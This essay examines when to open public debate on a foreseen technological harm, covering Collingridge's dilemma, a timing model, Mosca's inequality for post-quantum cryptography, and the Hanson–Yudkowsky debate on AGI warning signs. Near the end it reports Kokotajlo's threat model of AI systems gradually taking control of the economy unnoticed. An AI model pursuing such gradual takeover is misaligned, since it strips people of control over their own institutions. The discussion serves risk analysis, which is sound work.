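# When to Start Public Discussion of a Future Technological Problem

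## What is being timed, and why timing is hard

Advance public discussion is debate that extends beyond specialists about a problem nobody can yet observe. Public debates about cloning, genetic engineering, quantum computers and artificial intelligence have all been partly about effects that had not yet appeared. When to start such a debate is a question for technology assessment, the field that studies the likely effects of new technologies so that governments and firms can act on them. Decision theory and economics are also relevant.

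The choice usually arises when a group of people, often researchers who work on the technology, come to believe that it will cause a particular harm in ten or thirty years. They have an argument but no accident, patient or measurement to point to. If they go to the public now, they must persuade by reasoning alone, about a machine that may turn out quite different from the one they imagine. If they wait for such evidence, they will need much less persuasion but may find that every remedy has become expensive.

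### Four kinds of discussion

"Raising the issue" can mean very different actions, which vary most in the resources they require and how easily people can take them back.

Private research takes the fewest resources. A few people work on the problem on paper and circulate drafts, and if the worry proves unfounded, they drop it and hardly anyone notices. Expert meetings bring together specialists from several institutions, sometimes with officials. They take more resources and can leave behind a report or positions that participants may later feel bound to defend, but a series of workshops can still end quietly.

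Structured public dialogue brings in ordinary citizens under controlled conditions. In a citizens' jury, a dozen or two people question witnesses over several days and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a larger random sample answers a questionnaire, reads and discusses balanced material, and answers again, so the organisers can see how opinion moves. Both take months to prepare and cost a lot per participant, and they reach few people. Mass publicity (books, press campaigns, open letters, television) costs the least per person reached but is by far the hardest to withdraw, because a correction reaches only some of the people who heard the original claim.

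Public discussion here means only dialogue and mass publicity. Some disagreements about timing are probably about what form attention to a problem should take. A person who says it is too early to talk about a problem may mean that it is too early for newspaper coverage, and may be content to fund research on it.

Advocates of public dialogue want it "upstream", meaning early in the process of innovation, while designs are still open. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report the criticism that such exercises have stayed marginal because the people with power make the key commitments elsewhere, and often earlier still. They also see a risk that "invited" events can reinforce political choices instead of questioning them. A citizens' jury may be easy to undo partly because it has so little influence on decisions.

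### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. The Collingridge dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. A young technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

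Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal argument. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold. The first approach fails because early predictions are unreliable (the "prediction horn" of the dilemma). Reacting later fails because the technology has grown rigid (the "control horn"). People have built other technologies around it, so changing it means changing many of those too.

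Collingridge's own example was the motor car. He argued that in 1908 designers and lawmakers could still have altered the car and its use without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life that followed. Today those effects are well known, but the car is very hard to alter.

Collingridge's choice of year can be checked against a House of Lords debate on motor cars held on 29 July 1908. According to Hansard (1908), the official record of Parliament, Lord Willoughby complained of dust over roadside cottages, damage to horse-breeding, and 932 motor accidents with 215 deaths, a count made for him from the newspapers of 1907. People could already see these harms, as Collingridge's account would lead one to expect. The other half of his example, that cars were still easy to control, looks weaker, though control may have been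 easier then than it is now. The country had only about 60,000 cars, by the estimate of the motoring peer Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, yet Willoughby already spoke of a "very powerful motor industry" and said that the police could not enforce the speed limit of twenty miles an hour on the open road. Montagu warned that drastic legislation would hit many workers and a large amount of capital. A Royal Commission had reported two years earlier, and the government still had no bill.

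Leaded petrol poses a different problem for the dilemma. People had known since Roman times that lead poisons the nervous system. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1925, when leaded petrol was first being widely sold in the United States, many experts at a one-day hearing warned that it was likely to damage health. The phase-out began only in the 1970s. The experts' warning was not proof of harm, and the companies of 1925 could have pointed to real uncertainty. But the warning came near the start of the product's life, when on Collingridge's account change should have been easy, and leaded petrol still spread around the world.

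*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) distinguishes three assumptions behind the dilemma, which concern time, knowledge, and the power of the actors involved. The history of leaded petrol suggests that the assumption about power deserves as much attention as the one about knowledge, because an early discussion can produce a warning even when no one is able and willing to act on it.

### Correcting mistakes instead of predicting them

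Collingridge thought that people making decisions about a new technology should choose so that a mistake does little damage, rather than try to predict better. He took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that error is unavoidable and that no decision can be fully justified in advance. Standard decision theory has the decision maker assign probabilities to outcomes and choose the action with the best expected result, but Collingridge thought that nobody has such probabilities for a new technology.

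He called a decision "corrigible", or easy to correct, when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense. Several pieces of practical advice follow:

- Keep more than one technical option alive.
- Where the cost of a remedy is unknown, prefer options with low fixed costs, so that turning back wastes less money.
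- Prefer many small units to a few very large ones.
- Distrust technologies with long lead times, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure.

Nuclear power, the space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks all served him as examples of the inflexible kind.

He also distrusted forecasts because of what he called the "hedging circle". Planners who fear an electricity shortage assume demand will grow strongly and build for that growth. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right. Energy efficiency and smaller local plants look riskier because planners are mainly trying to avoid falling short of the forecast.

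If Collingridge is right, early discussion should be about how easily a technology could be changed, rather than the usual question of whether some harm will arrive in thirty years. People could ask how large the plants will be, how much money a change of course would waste, and how soon anyone would notice a fault. Collingridge held that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings.

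Croy disputes this claim. Correctability costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on the air, nobody could judge how much to spend on monitoring it. Where ignorance is complete, there is no reason to prefer the correctable design to any other. But Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the effects of the electric car than one in 1908 could say about the petrol car. He therefore proposes a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be correctable. This seems the better position, and it means that Collingridge's answer reduces the need for prediction but does not remove it.

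De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, uses quantum computing to make a related point. Large quantum computers could undermine the security protocols now in use. This danger comes from the machine's core capability, so a more adaptable design would not remove it, and somebody has to think about it beforehand.

The objections in Genus and Stirling are more political. Collingridge wanted change to proceed in small reversible steps, which they find hard to square with problems such as climate change that seem to require urgent and sweeping change. They allow that small steps may add up to something radical, but the tension remains. Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in public debate about it for as long as it was in use. Yet he did not explain how to determine in advance who is affected, or how those people could gain real influence over decisions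 against stronger interests. This is a serious gap for the timing of discussion, because the people a problem will hurt often do not know they have a stake in it until it becomes visible.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest version implies. New technologies often carry familiar risks. A novel engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what combustion gives off even if nobody understands the engine's wider effects. Regulators tend to address such risks late and then catch up, as they did with car exhausts.

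The article even counts nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, as a success. It gives zero projected radiation deaths for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths for Chernobyl, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. It credits redundant layers of safety equipment and the small number of technically competent operators for this safety record. This answers the fear of accidents fairly well, but not Collingridge's other complaint, that a country that builds reactors and then regrets it has committed enormous sums for decades.

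The same article makes two important qualifications. Catching up late works only if the natural system doesn't collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible loss in the meantime. The hard cases are those where the mechanism of harm is newly identified, where the danger depends heavily on how people and governments respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined set of capabilities. The history of car exhausts offers little reassurance to a group that foresees a problem of one of these kinds.

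### Too early and too late

Public discussion of a technology can start too early or too late. If it starts when little about the technology is settled, people must argue over guesses, and the debate is out of date by the time the technology appears. If it starts once the technology is entrenched, people know what they would like to change, but changing it has become too difficult.

The usual objection to early discussion is that it treats a hypothetical scenario, which depends on several assumptions, as an actual problem. De Jong traces this objection to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who complained that ethicists do this. People who could have been working on existing problems then spend their time on the scenario. De Jong accepts much of this but notes that even an unlikely scenario may deserve attention if its effects would be vast.

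She proposes matching the question to the maturity of the technology. While a technology is still mostly promises, people can usefully ask who is making them, what assumptions lie behind them, and who will live with the results without having had a say. Detailed argument about consequences should wait until the technology is mature enough to support it. She grades this maturity in "Ethics Readiness Levels", modelled on the scale engineers use to rate how close a technology is to working.

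The proposal partly answers the "too early" charge, because examining a company's present claims requires little speculation about the future. It is less useful to a group that foresees one definite harm. That group's claim is about consequences, so it needs to know whether other people could still do something useful if they heard the claim later.

### Four quantities on one timeline

To state that question exactly one needs four lengths of time. Two of them run from today, and the others start when people start.

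| Quantity | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility date (V) | today | the day when people can observe the problem directly and no longer have to argue for it |
| Deliberation time (D) | the opening of discussion | a decision |
| Lead time (L) | the decision | a working response |
| Point of no return (R) | today | the day after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm at acceptable cost |

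On a timeline starting today, V and R are points, and D and L are consecutive intervals. Opening the discussion later delays both intervals. The definitions don't fix the order of V and R, so a problem may become visible long before the point of no return or only after it.

For leaded petrol, D was about half a century, from the American hearing of 1925 to the first phase-outs in the 1970s. L was much shorter in at least one case. European states adopted a protocol on leaded petrol in 1998, and Needleman and Gee date the phase-out under it to the years up to 2005. In the 1908 debate on motor cars, the government's spokesman in the Lords defended the delay since the Royal Commission. Hansard records his hope that the delay would bring more general agreement, so that a new law could be permanent and not need continual tinkering. He was accepting a longer D in exchange for a better decision,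 and he wanted a permanent law where Collingridge would have advised one that was easy to change.

V and R are harder to pin down than they look in the table. A toxicologist with a laboratory may see a harm years before a voter does. R depends on what cost people find acceptable, which is as much a value judgement as a fact about the technology. R can also differ between victims, since a ban on leaded petrol protects children not yet born but does much less for those who have already breathed the fumes.

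These lengths also change over time. L tends to grow as a technology spreads and other things come to depend on it, which is the control half of Collingridge's dilemma. D may shrink once V has passed, because people no longer have to be convinced that the problem exists, or it may grow because the industry now has more to defend. Estimates of all four should improve as the technology takes shape, and the economist Robin Hanson's case for waiting rests partly on such gains in knowledge. Whether a group has time to wait for them depends on how D and L together compare with V and R.

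## Comparing the time a response needs with the time that warning gives

Suppose a group opens public discussion of a problem t years from today. People reach a decision at t + D and have a working response at t + D + L. The response comes in time only if t + D + L is no greater than R. A group that waits until everyone can see the problem has chosen t = V, so waiting is safe only if

V + D + L ≤ R.

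If L + D is greater than R, discussion has to start before the problem is visible, at time R − L − D at the latest.

In an invented example with today as year 0, people first see the harm in year 10, argue about it for three years and need five more to put a remedy in place. The remedy is ready in year 18, three years after the point of no return in year 15. To be in time, the discussion would have to open by year 7, three years before anyone sees the harm. If the point of no return were year 6, the discussion would have had to open two years ago, and opening it today could only limit the damage.

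Even when this condition shows that waiting is unsafe, early discussion may fail, because D may be much longer for a problem nobody can see. If legislators refuse to act on an argument alone, a debate that opens in year 7 may still produce no decision until year 12, and the early start will only have shortened the debate after year 10. Early discussion may also be worthwhile when waiting is safe, since an early remedy may be cheaper. Nobody knows V or R exactly, so in practice a group has to estimate how likely the sum is to exceed R and how much it would lose if that happened.

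### What sets the point of no return

Some harms become permanent because people release something they can't take back. In 1935 scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles in the sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and have been spreading across northern Australia since, and removing them now would cost more than any realistic budget. Similarly, the owner of a stolen file can't make it secret again once enough strangers have copies.

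Harm can also come from a stock that builds up. Factories have largely stopped making the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but the gases already in the air break down slowly, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. If a stock stands at S today, grows by f a year with almost no decay, and becomes dangerous at S*, then R = (S* − S)/f. The stock keeps growing during the D + L years the response takes, so discussion has to open while the stock is still at least f × (D + L) below S*. A group that waits until the stock reaches S* will finish its response D + L years too late.

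The owners of an installed base (the cars, power stations or industrial controllers already in use), by contrast, can replace it if they are willing to pay, but the price depends heavily on how much notice they get. An owner who hears of the problem ten years ahead can buy a better model when the old one wears out, but one who hears late has to scrap working equipment.

Finally, firms and workers who earn their living from a technology come to defend it. Their resistance is hard to overcome but need not be permanent, as the end of leaded petrol shows. It mostly lengthens D, so a planner who has already allowed for a long political fight in D should not also move R earlier because of it.

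An unrecallable release can never be reversed, and a slowly decaying stock cannot be reversed within a human lifetime. An installed base and the interests around it can be undone, though doing so is expensive. De Jong writes of "practically irreversible" decisions that accumulate as a technology matures, and "practically" allows that they could still be undone. A government that has missed an R that is only expensive to reverse may decide in an emergency to pay for the reversal. People who warn of a point of no return should say which kind they mean.

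### Mosca's inequality

Encryption involves both sorts. When a customer connects to a bank's website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to set up a secret key. This relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. The most common systems are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys. The best attack on a 2048-bit RSA key with an ordinary computer would take about 2<sup>112</sup> operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break both systems. No such machine exists yet, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once one is built, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt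 later".

Shor's result makes encryption an unusually favourable case for early discussion. Any specialist can check the mathematical argument that predicts the harm, so only the date is open to dispute. Most groups warning about a future technology have no argument this strong.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that the world must change its encryption before large quantum computers exist, and that systems meant to keep long-term secrets must change even sooner. Michele Mosca's name is now attached to a simple inequality. As *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) states it, an organisation has to act when

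x + y > z,

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until a capable machine arrives.

This is the general condition in different letters. A message sent in year t has to stay secret until year t + x. If the machine arrives before then, whoever recorded the message can read it while it still matters. The last safe year to send such a message under the old encryption is therefore z − x, which is R. A migration that starts today finishes in year y, so y is L. The requirement that L be no greater than R becomes y ≤ z − x, which fails when x + y > z. D has no separate letter because Mosca's y has to include the time an organisation spends deciding. A planner who relies only on the engineers' estimate of y will set it too low.

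If x = 10, y = 8 and z = 12, then R is year 2, but the migration finishes only in year 8. An adversary who records traffic between those years will be able to read it while it is still sensitive. For instance, a message from year 5 has to stay secret until year 15, and the machine arrives in year 12. The organisation would have had to start migrating six years ago to protect everything.

If the organisation instead waits for the machine to exist, V equals z, the migration finishes in year 20, and the exposed period grows from six years to eighteen. This plan works only if z + y ≤ z − x, which requires x + y to be zero or less, so it fails for any organisation that has secrets to keep or needs time to migrate. An organisation that has missed R still gains by starting now, because each year of delay adds one more year of readable traffic.

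Real values of x and y vary widely. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts x at roughly five to ten years for payment-card data, the patient's lifetime for health records, and 25, 50 or 75 years for classified information. It puts y at a few months to two years for cloud payment systems, and at ten to more than twenty years for embedded and industrial equipment. With z still at 12, a card company with x = 5 and y = 2 could wait until year 5 to start, while an agency with secrets it must protect for 25 years passed its R thirteen years ago.

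The inequality's weakness is that it treats z as a known number. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, instead has planners migrate once the estimated probability of the machine's arrival crosses a threshold. Mosca's rule is the special case in which the date is certain. (*GAUGE* also swaps the letters x and y, which leaves the sum unchanged.) *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* compares four families of timing models and finds that they give conflicting advice because they differ in how they represent the machine's arrival, which discount rate they use, and whether they count the interception of data as a harm today. Whether interception counts as a harm today seems to me less a modelling choice than a fact about R, though nobody suffers from an intercepted message until someone can read it.

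### Estimates and deadlines in 2026

The American standards body NIST called for new algorithms in 2016 and adopted the first three standards (FIPS 203, 204 and 205) in 2024, so eight years of L passed before most organisations could begin to migrate. NIST's draft transition plan would deprecate the vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. *GAUGE* tests the 2035 date by adding a three-year migration and the secrecy lifetime of the data. By this calculation, a machine arriving before about 2063 would expose some 25-year secrets, so the 2035 date is defensible for short-lived data but too late for data that must stay secret longer.

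Researchers have sharply cut their estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. They measure size in physical qubits, the computer's hardware units, most of which correct errors in the others. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered that estimate to less than one million under the same hardware assumptions. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than half a million similar qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes.

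Two other estimates from 2026 are far lower but depend on different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses individual atoms as qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits that suppress bit-flips, one of the two main types of error.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
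|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

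The fall from 20 million to under one million is the most informative comparison, because only the methods changed. The cat-qubit figure depends on qubits that go about a hundred years without a bit-flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If they last only an hour, the count rises to about 45,000. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which develops these qubits, and ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* notes that the work has not yet been peer-reviewed. Existing machines have trapped more than 6,000 atoms but have shown error-corrected processing on at most 500.

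None of these counts gives a date for z, and Babbush and colleagues doubt that public demonstrations on smaller keys would give reliable warning. But a lower count probably means a shorter z, and R = z − x then shrinks by the same number of years, while y does not change. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports NIST's draft dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

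Governments and firms have since chosen earlier dates. Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), requires the most important American federal systems, apart from national security systems, to adopt the new encryption for setting up keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* says these deadlines are four to five years earlier than the previous ones, and that the European Union's roadmap also gives critical infrastructure until 2030. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets 2029 for the company's own migration.

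The order of the two federal deadlines fits Mosca's reasoning. A digital signature proves who sent a message or issued a software update, and a forger can't use a quantum computer before it exists. For most signatures, x is therefore zero and R equals z, which leaves more time. Google, by contrast, has put signatures and other authentication first. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, infers that Google fears a capable machine as early as 2030, but this inference about a competitor's motives is weak evidence about z.

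Cryptocurrencies show how much of y can be deliberation. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) models the migration of Bitcoin and Ethereum, whose owners prove ownership by signature. A migration begun in 2026 finishes around 2029 to 2031, well before 2035, the model's early date for a quantum computer that could forge those signatures. The migration finishes too late only if disagreement delays the start until about 2033 and the computer arrives early, so the main constraint is D. The margin looks thinner if Google's fears are right, since a computer in 2030 could arrive before even a migration begun in 2026 is complete. For some coins, no start is early enough. Babbush and colleagues count about 1.7 million bitcoin in an old format that leaves the public key permanently visible. If the owners have lost their private keys, nobody can move these coins to safety or recover them once they are stolen.

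Migrating too quickly is also risky. In 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in 62 minutes, according to Techzine. An organisation that had relied on SIKE alone would have had to migrate twice. Pappalardo and colleagues want migration to begin immediately but recommend hybrid schemes, which combine old and new encryption, during the transition.

### Whether a crisis shortens the response

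The comparison so far uses the same D and L before and after the problem appears, but people may work much faster in an emergency. If a crisis multiplies the response time by some fraction k, waiting is safe when V + k(D + L) ≤ R. In the invented example, five years separate V from R and the ordinary response takes eight, so a crisis would have to cut the response time by at least three-eighths, which seems possible.

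The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence for the objection. New vaccines had commonly taken about ten years, and the fastest until then, the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, took about four. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna gave a volunteer the first trial dose in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. A plan based on the usual ten years would have overestimated the time needed by a factor of about ten. Much of this speed came from the emergency. Companies overlapped trial stages normally run one after another, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The disease was also so common that large trials produced clear results within months.

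But the developers relied on research done well before January 2020. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify messenger RNA so that it provokes less of an unwanted immune reaction. Work on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS had pointed to the spike protein as the target, and by 2017 researchers knew how to hold that protein in the shape a vaccine needs. In 2018, regulators had approved a drug that used similar fatty particles to carry RNA into cells. Measured from 2005, L was about fifteen years, and the crisis sped up only the last year of work. Without such groundwork, a response can take much longer. Researchers identified HIV in 1983, and decades of urgent, well-funded work have still not produced a licensed vaccine.

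The COVID-19 vaccine response was the fastest in history, but for many people it still came after R. Official counts put deaths from the disease at about 1.8 million by the end of 2020, when vaccination had barely begun.

The case supports early work more strongly than early *public* discussion. Karikó and Weissman needed a laboratory and grants, but they did not need public discussion of messenger RNA. The SARS and MERS outbreaks had also already revealed part of the danger. Research that specialists had done quietly was mostly what shortened L in 2020, and a group that foresees a problem may be able to get such research started without publicity. Public discussion becomes necessary when the preparation needs money, laws or changes of habit that specialists cannot arrange among themselves.

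Encryption now has its groundwork as well, in the 2024 standards, and an emergency would probably make cloud services migrate much faster. It would do less to speed up the replacement of a controller inside a power station, which someone has to do by hand. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* warns that there is no quick fix for broken cryptography unless a replacement is already in place. Even the fastest migration would not protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded. If L were zero, every computer in the world would change its encryption on the day the machine appeared. In Mosca's example that day is in year 12, but secrets that must be kept for ten years needed the change by year 2.

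## Whether the problem will show itself in time

Comparing V with R helps only if someone can estimate V, and few technologies have a mathematical result like Shor's to base an estimate on. The longest argument about V concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental work a person can. Some people expect small failures to reveal its dangers well before they become serious. Others think that clear signs will come too late, or that people will see them and still not act.

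Robin Hanson has argued that the signs will come in time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that people should usually wait until a problem has appeared in some substantial form before they try to solve it. He held this view partly because people gain knowledge and money by waiting, and partly because he thought most things go wrong often and on a small scale. A car crash, for example, happens in one place and kills few people, so engineers can wait for actual crashes and learn from them. He doubted that AI would cause many problems that people would have to coordinate against before any concrete sign appeared.

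### Whether progress comes in jumps

Whether AI will resemble cars in this respect depends on its "lumpiness", the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. If systems improve in small steps, weak ones will probably cause minor trouble before strong ones can cause a disaster. But if one laboratory's system can go from harmless to overwhelming within weeks, there may be no minor trouble to learn from.

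Hanson thinks innovation is rarely lumpy, and he measures this partly by how often researchers cite each other's papers. Most papers get few citations, and the most-cited ones account for a fairly small share of the total. He told AI Impacts that the pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics, but he also granted that mathematics has unusually powerful core results. If citation counts don't identify those results, they might not identify a breakthrough in AI either.

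He also pointed to a record of the performance of the best available locomotive since about 1800. Performance rises fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. This is better evidence than citations because it measures what the machines could do. However, the record only covers improvements to a machine that already existed, whereas the worry about AGI is partly about the arrival of a new kind of machine.

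The history of AI is a closer comparison. Hanson counted earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people saw a machine do something no machine had done before and concluded that much more would soon follow. He considered AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016, a jump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He recalled an analysis in which progress at Go looked abrupt over time but ordinary when plotted against computing power. That is only partly reassuring, because a laboratory that suddenly spends ten times as much on computing can still surprise everyone else.

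Hanson added in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that jumps in narrow technologies average out over a broad field. A new engine may transform one kind of vehicle while transport as a whole improves gradually. Mental work is a broader category than transport or energy, so a sudden jump across all of it would be larger than any previous jump in either field.

People disagree about this because they disagree about what intelligence is. Hanson thinks a mind works through many specialised tools, so no single insight could improve all of it at once. People who expect a jump suspect that a few simple principles account for most of intelligence. Human evolution is a difficult case for Hanson's view. He accepts the standard account, in which modest improvements in observing, imitating and speaking carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate knowledge over generations.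 The brain changed in small steps, but humans then took over the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards. Gradual improvements to the parts of a technology may therefore still produce a sudden change in what it can do.

Hanson concedes that a sudden, concentrated jump in AI would justify early work. In an interview with AI Impacts, he said that if AI appeared all at once, in one place and beyond anyone's influence, people could act only beforehand. Since nobody would know the date, they would have to start now. He gave this scenario a low but nonzero probability. More than a decade earlier, he had debated such a jump, nicknamed "foom", with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of advanced AI and thought it likely.

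### The odds with and without jumps

Hanson illustrated the difference with numbers. Suppose people expect to wait 200 years on average for human-level AI. If progress is as lumpy as possible, AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, so the yearly chance is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If a response takes D + L = 15 years and starts today, the chance that AI arrives first is

1 − 0.995<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.07, or about 7%.

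The chance of arrival stays at 0.5% a year however long people have already waited. A group that waits for a sign gets none before the arrival, which is also when it becomes too late. V then equals R, so waiting fails if a response takes any time.

Hanson suggested that if progress is smooth, the wait may turn out 10% shorter or longer, which puts the date between 180 and 220 years away. The chance of an arrival within fifteen years is then practically nil, and a group could start as late as year 165 and still finish in time, but it would have to know roughly where it stood on the timeline. Hanson thinks experienced researchers do know, because they have seen many hard problems and can list the ones that remain. If a field has taken seventy years to get halfway, it is unlikely to cover the other half in five.

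These results depend as much on the expected wait of 200 years as on the lumpiness. The table repeats the calculation for an expected wait of 25 years, again assuming a response takes 15 years.

| Expected wait | Chance that AI arrives first, if every year is equally likely | Chance that AI arrives first, if the date is certain to within 10% | Latest safe start, if the date is certain to within 10% |
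|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 7% | practically nil | year 165 |
| 25 years | 46% | practically nil | year 7 |

In his 2022 post, Hanson asked why early work on controlling AI should be especially valuable if AI progress doesn't come in unusually large jumps. One answer is that the problem may arrive soon. If progress is smooth and the problem is 25 years away, a group that starts today will still finish in time, but it can't delay starting for long.

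Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, gave another answer in *Linkpost*, a discussion thread about Hanson's post. He argued that AI systems could take control gradually. A sceptic in the thread doubted that such systems would naturally unite against people, who build them and put them to work in human society. Kokotajlo replied with an imagined island, Atlantis, that hires European workers and craftsmen from 1500 onwards but forbids its own people to learn how European technology works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy, including research. There are plenty of signs, but each looks like ordinary trade, and R may pass long before anyone recognises a problem. The sceptic's doubt is a reason to think such a takeover less likely, but it doesn't suggest that people would notice one in time.

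### Signs that nobody feels safe acting on

Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), focuses on how people respond to warning signs. He starts with an experiment, published by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five out of eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wanted to look panicky, so they all tried to appear calm while glancing at the others, who looked calm for the same reason.

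He argues that a fire alarm helps mainly by removing embarrassment. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. He expects no such alarm for AGI. Signs may well appear, but he thinks the smoke is "always going to be arguable".

Part of his reason is that an impressive achievement can mean either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, adds that people once proposed Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near. Machines have since managed all of these, and most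 people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

Experts may not see an invention coming either. By Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concludes that only people inside the leading project are likely to know that a breakthrough is close.

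These examples are selective, since experts have also predicted breakthroughs that took much longer than they expected, including several in AI. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but claims that the future looks much the same to them whether they are right or wrong. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player expects to need twenty more. People who can't tell how far a field has come are in the same position, even if the field is advancing smoothly.

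Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of ambiguous sentences on which the best recent result was between 50 and 60%. Within months a system had reached about 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but made it look much less safe.

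Yudkowsky and Hanson draw different lessons from the same result in surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of 352 researchers published in 2017, some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could take over every occupation. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first within 44 years and of the second within 121 years. Yudkowsky infers that the researchers had no real model of future progress. Hanson attributes such gaps to "far mode", the abstract thinking people use for distant things, in which they trust simple theories and overlook messy obstacles. He therefore puts more weight on researchers' accounts of the past twenty years of progress in their own specialities, which point to a much longer wait.

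A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a more mundane explanation. The researchers who gave the later date had first answered questions about particular jobs, and they may have placed each harder job later than the last. The gap remained in the 2023 edition of the survey, in which the median dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

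### How people act without an alarm

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She tentatively accepts that the fear of looking afraid makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She suspects that students leave a dormitory when the alarm sounds largely because an authority decided long before that they must. People have to build that kind of alarm, and nobody has built one for AI.

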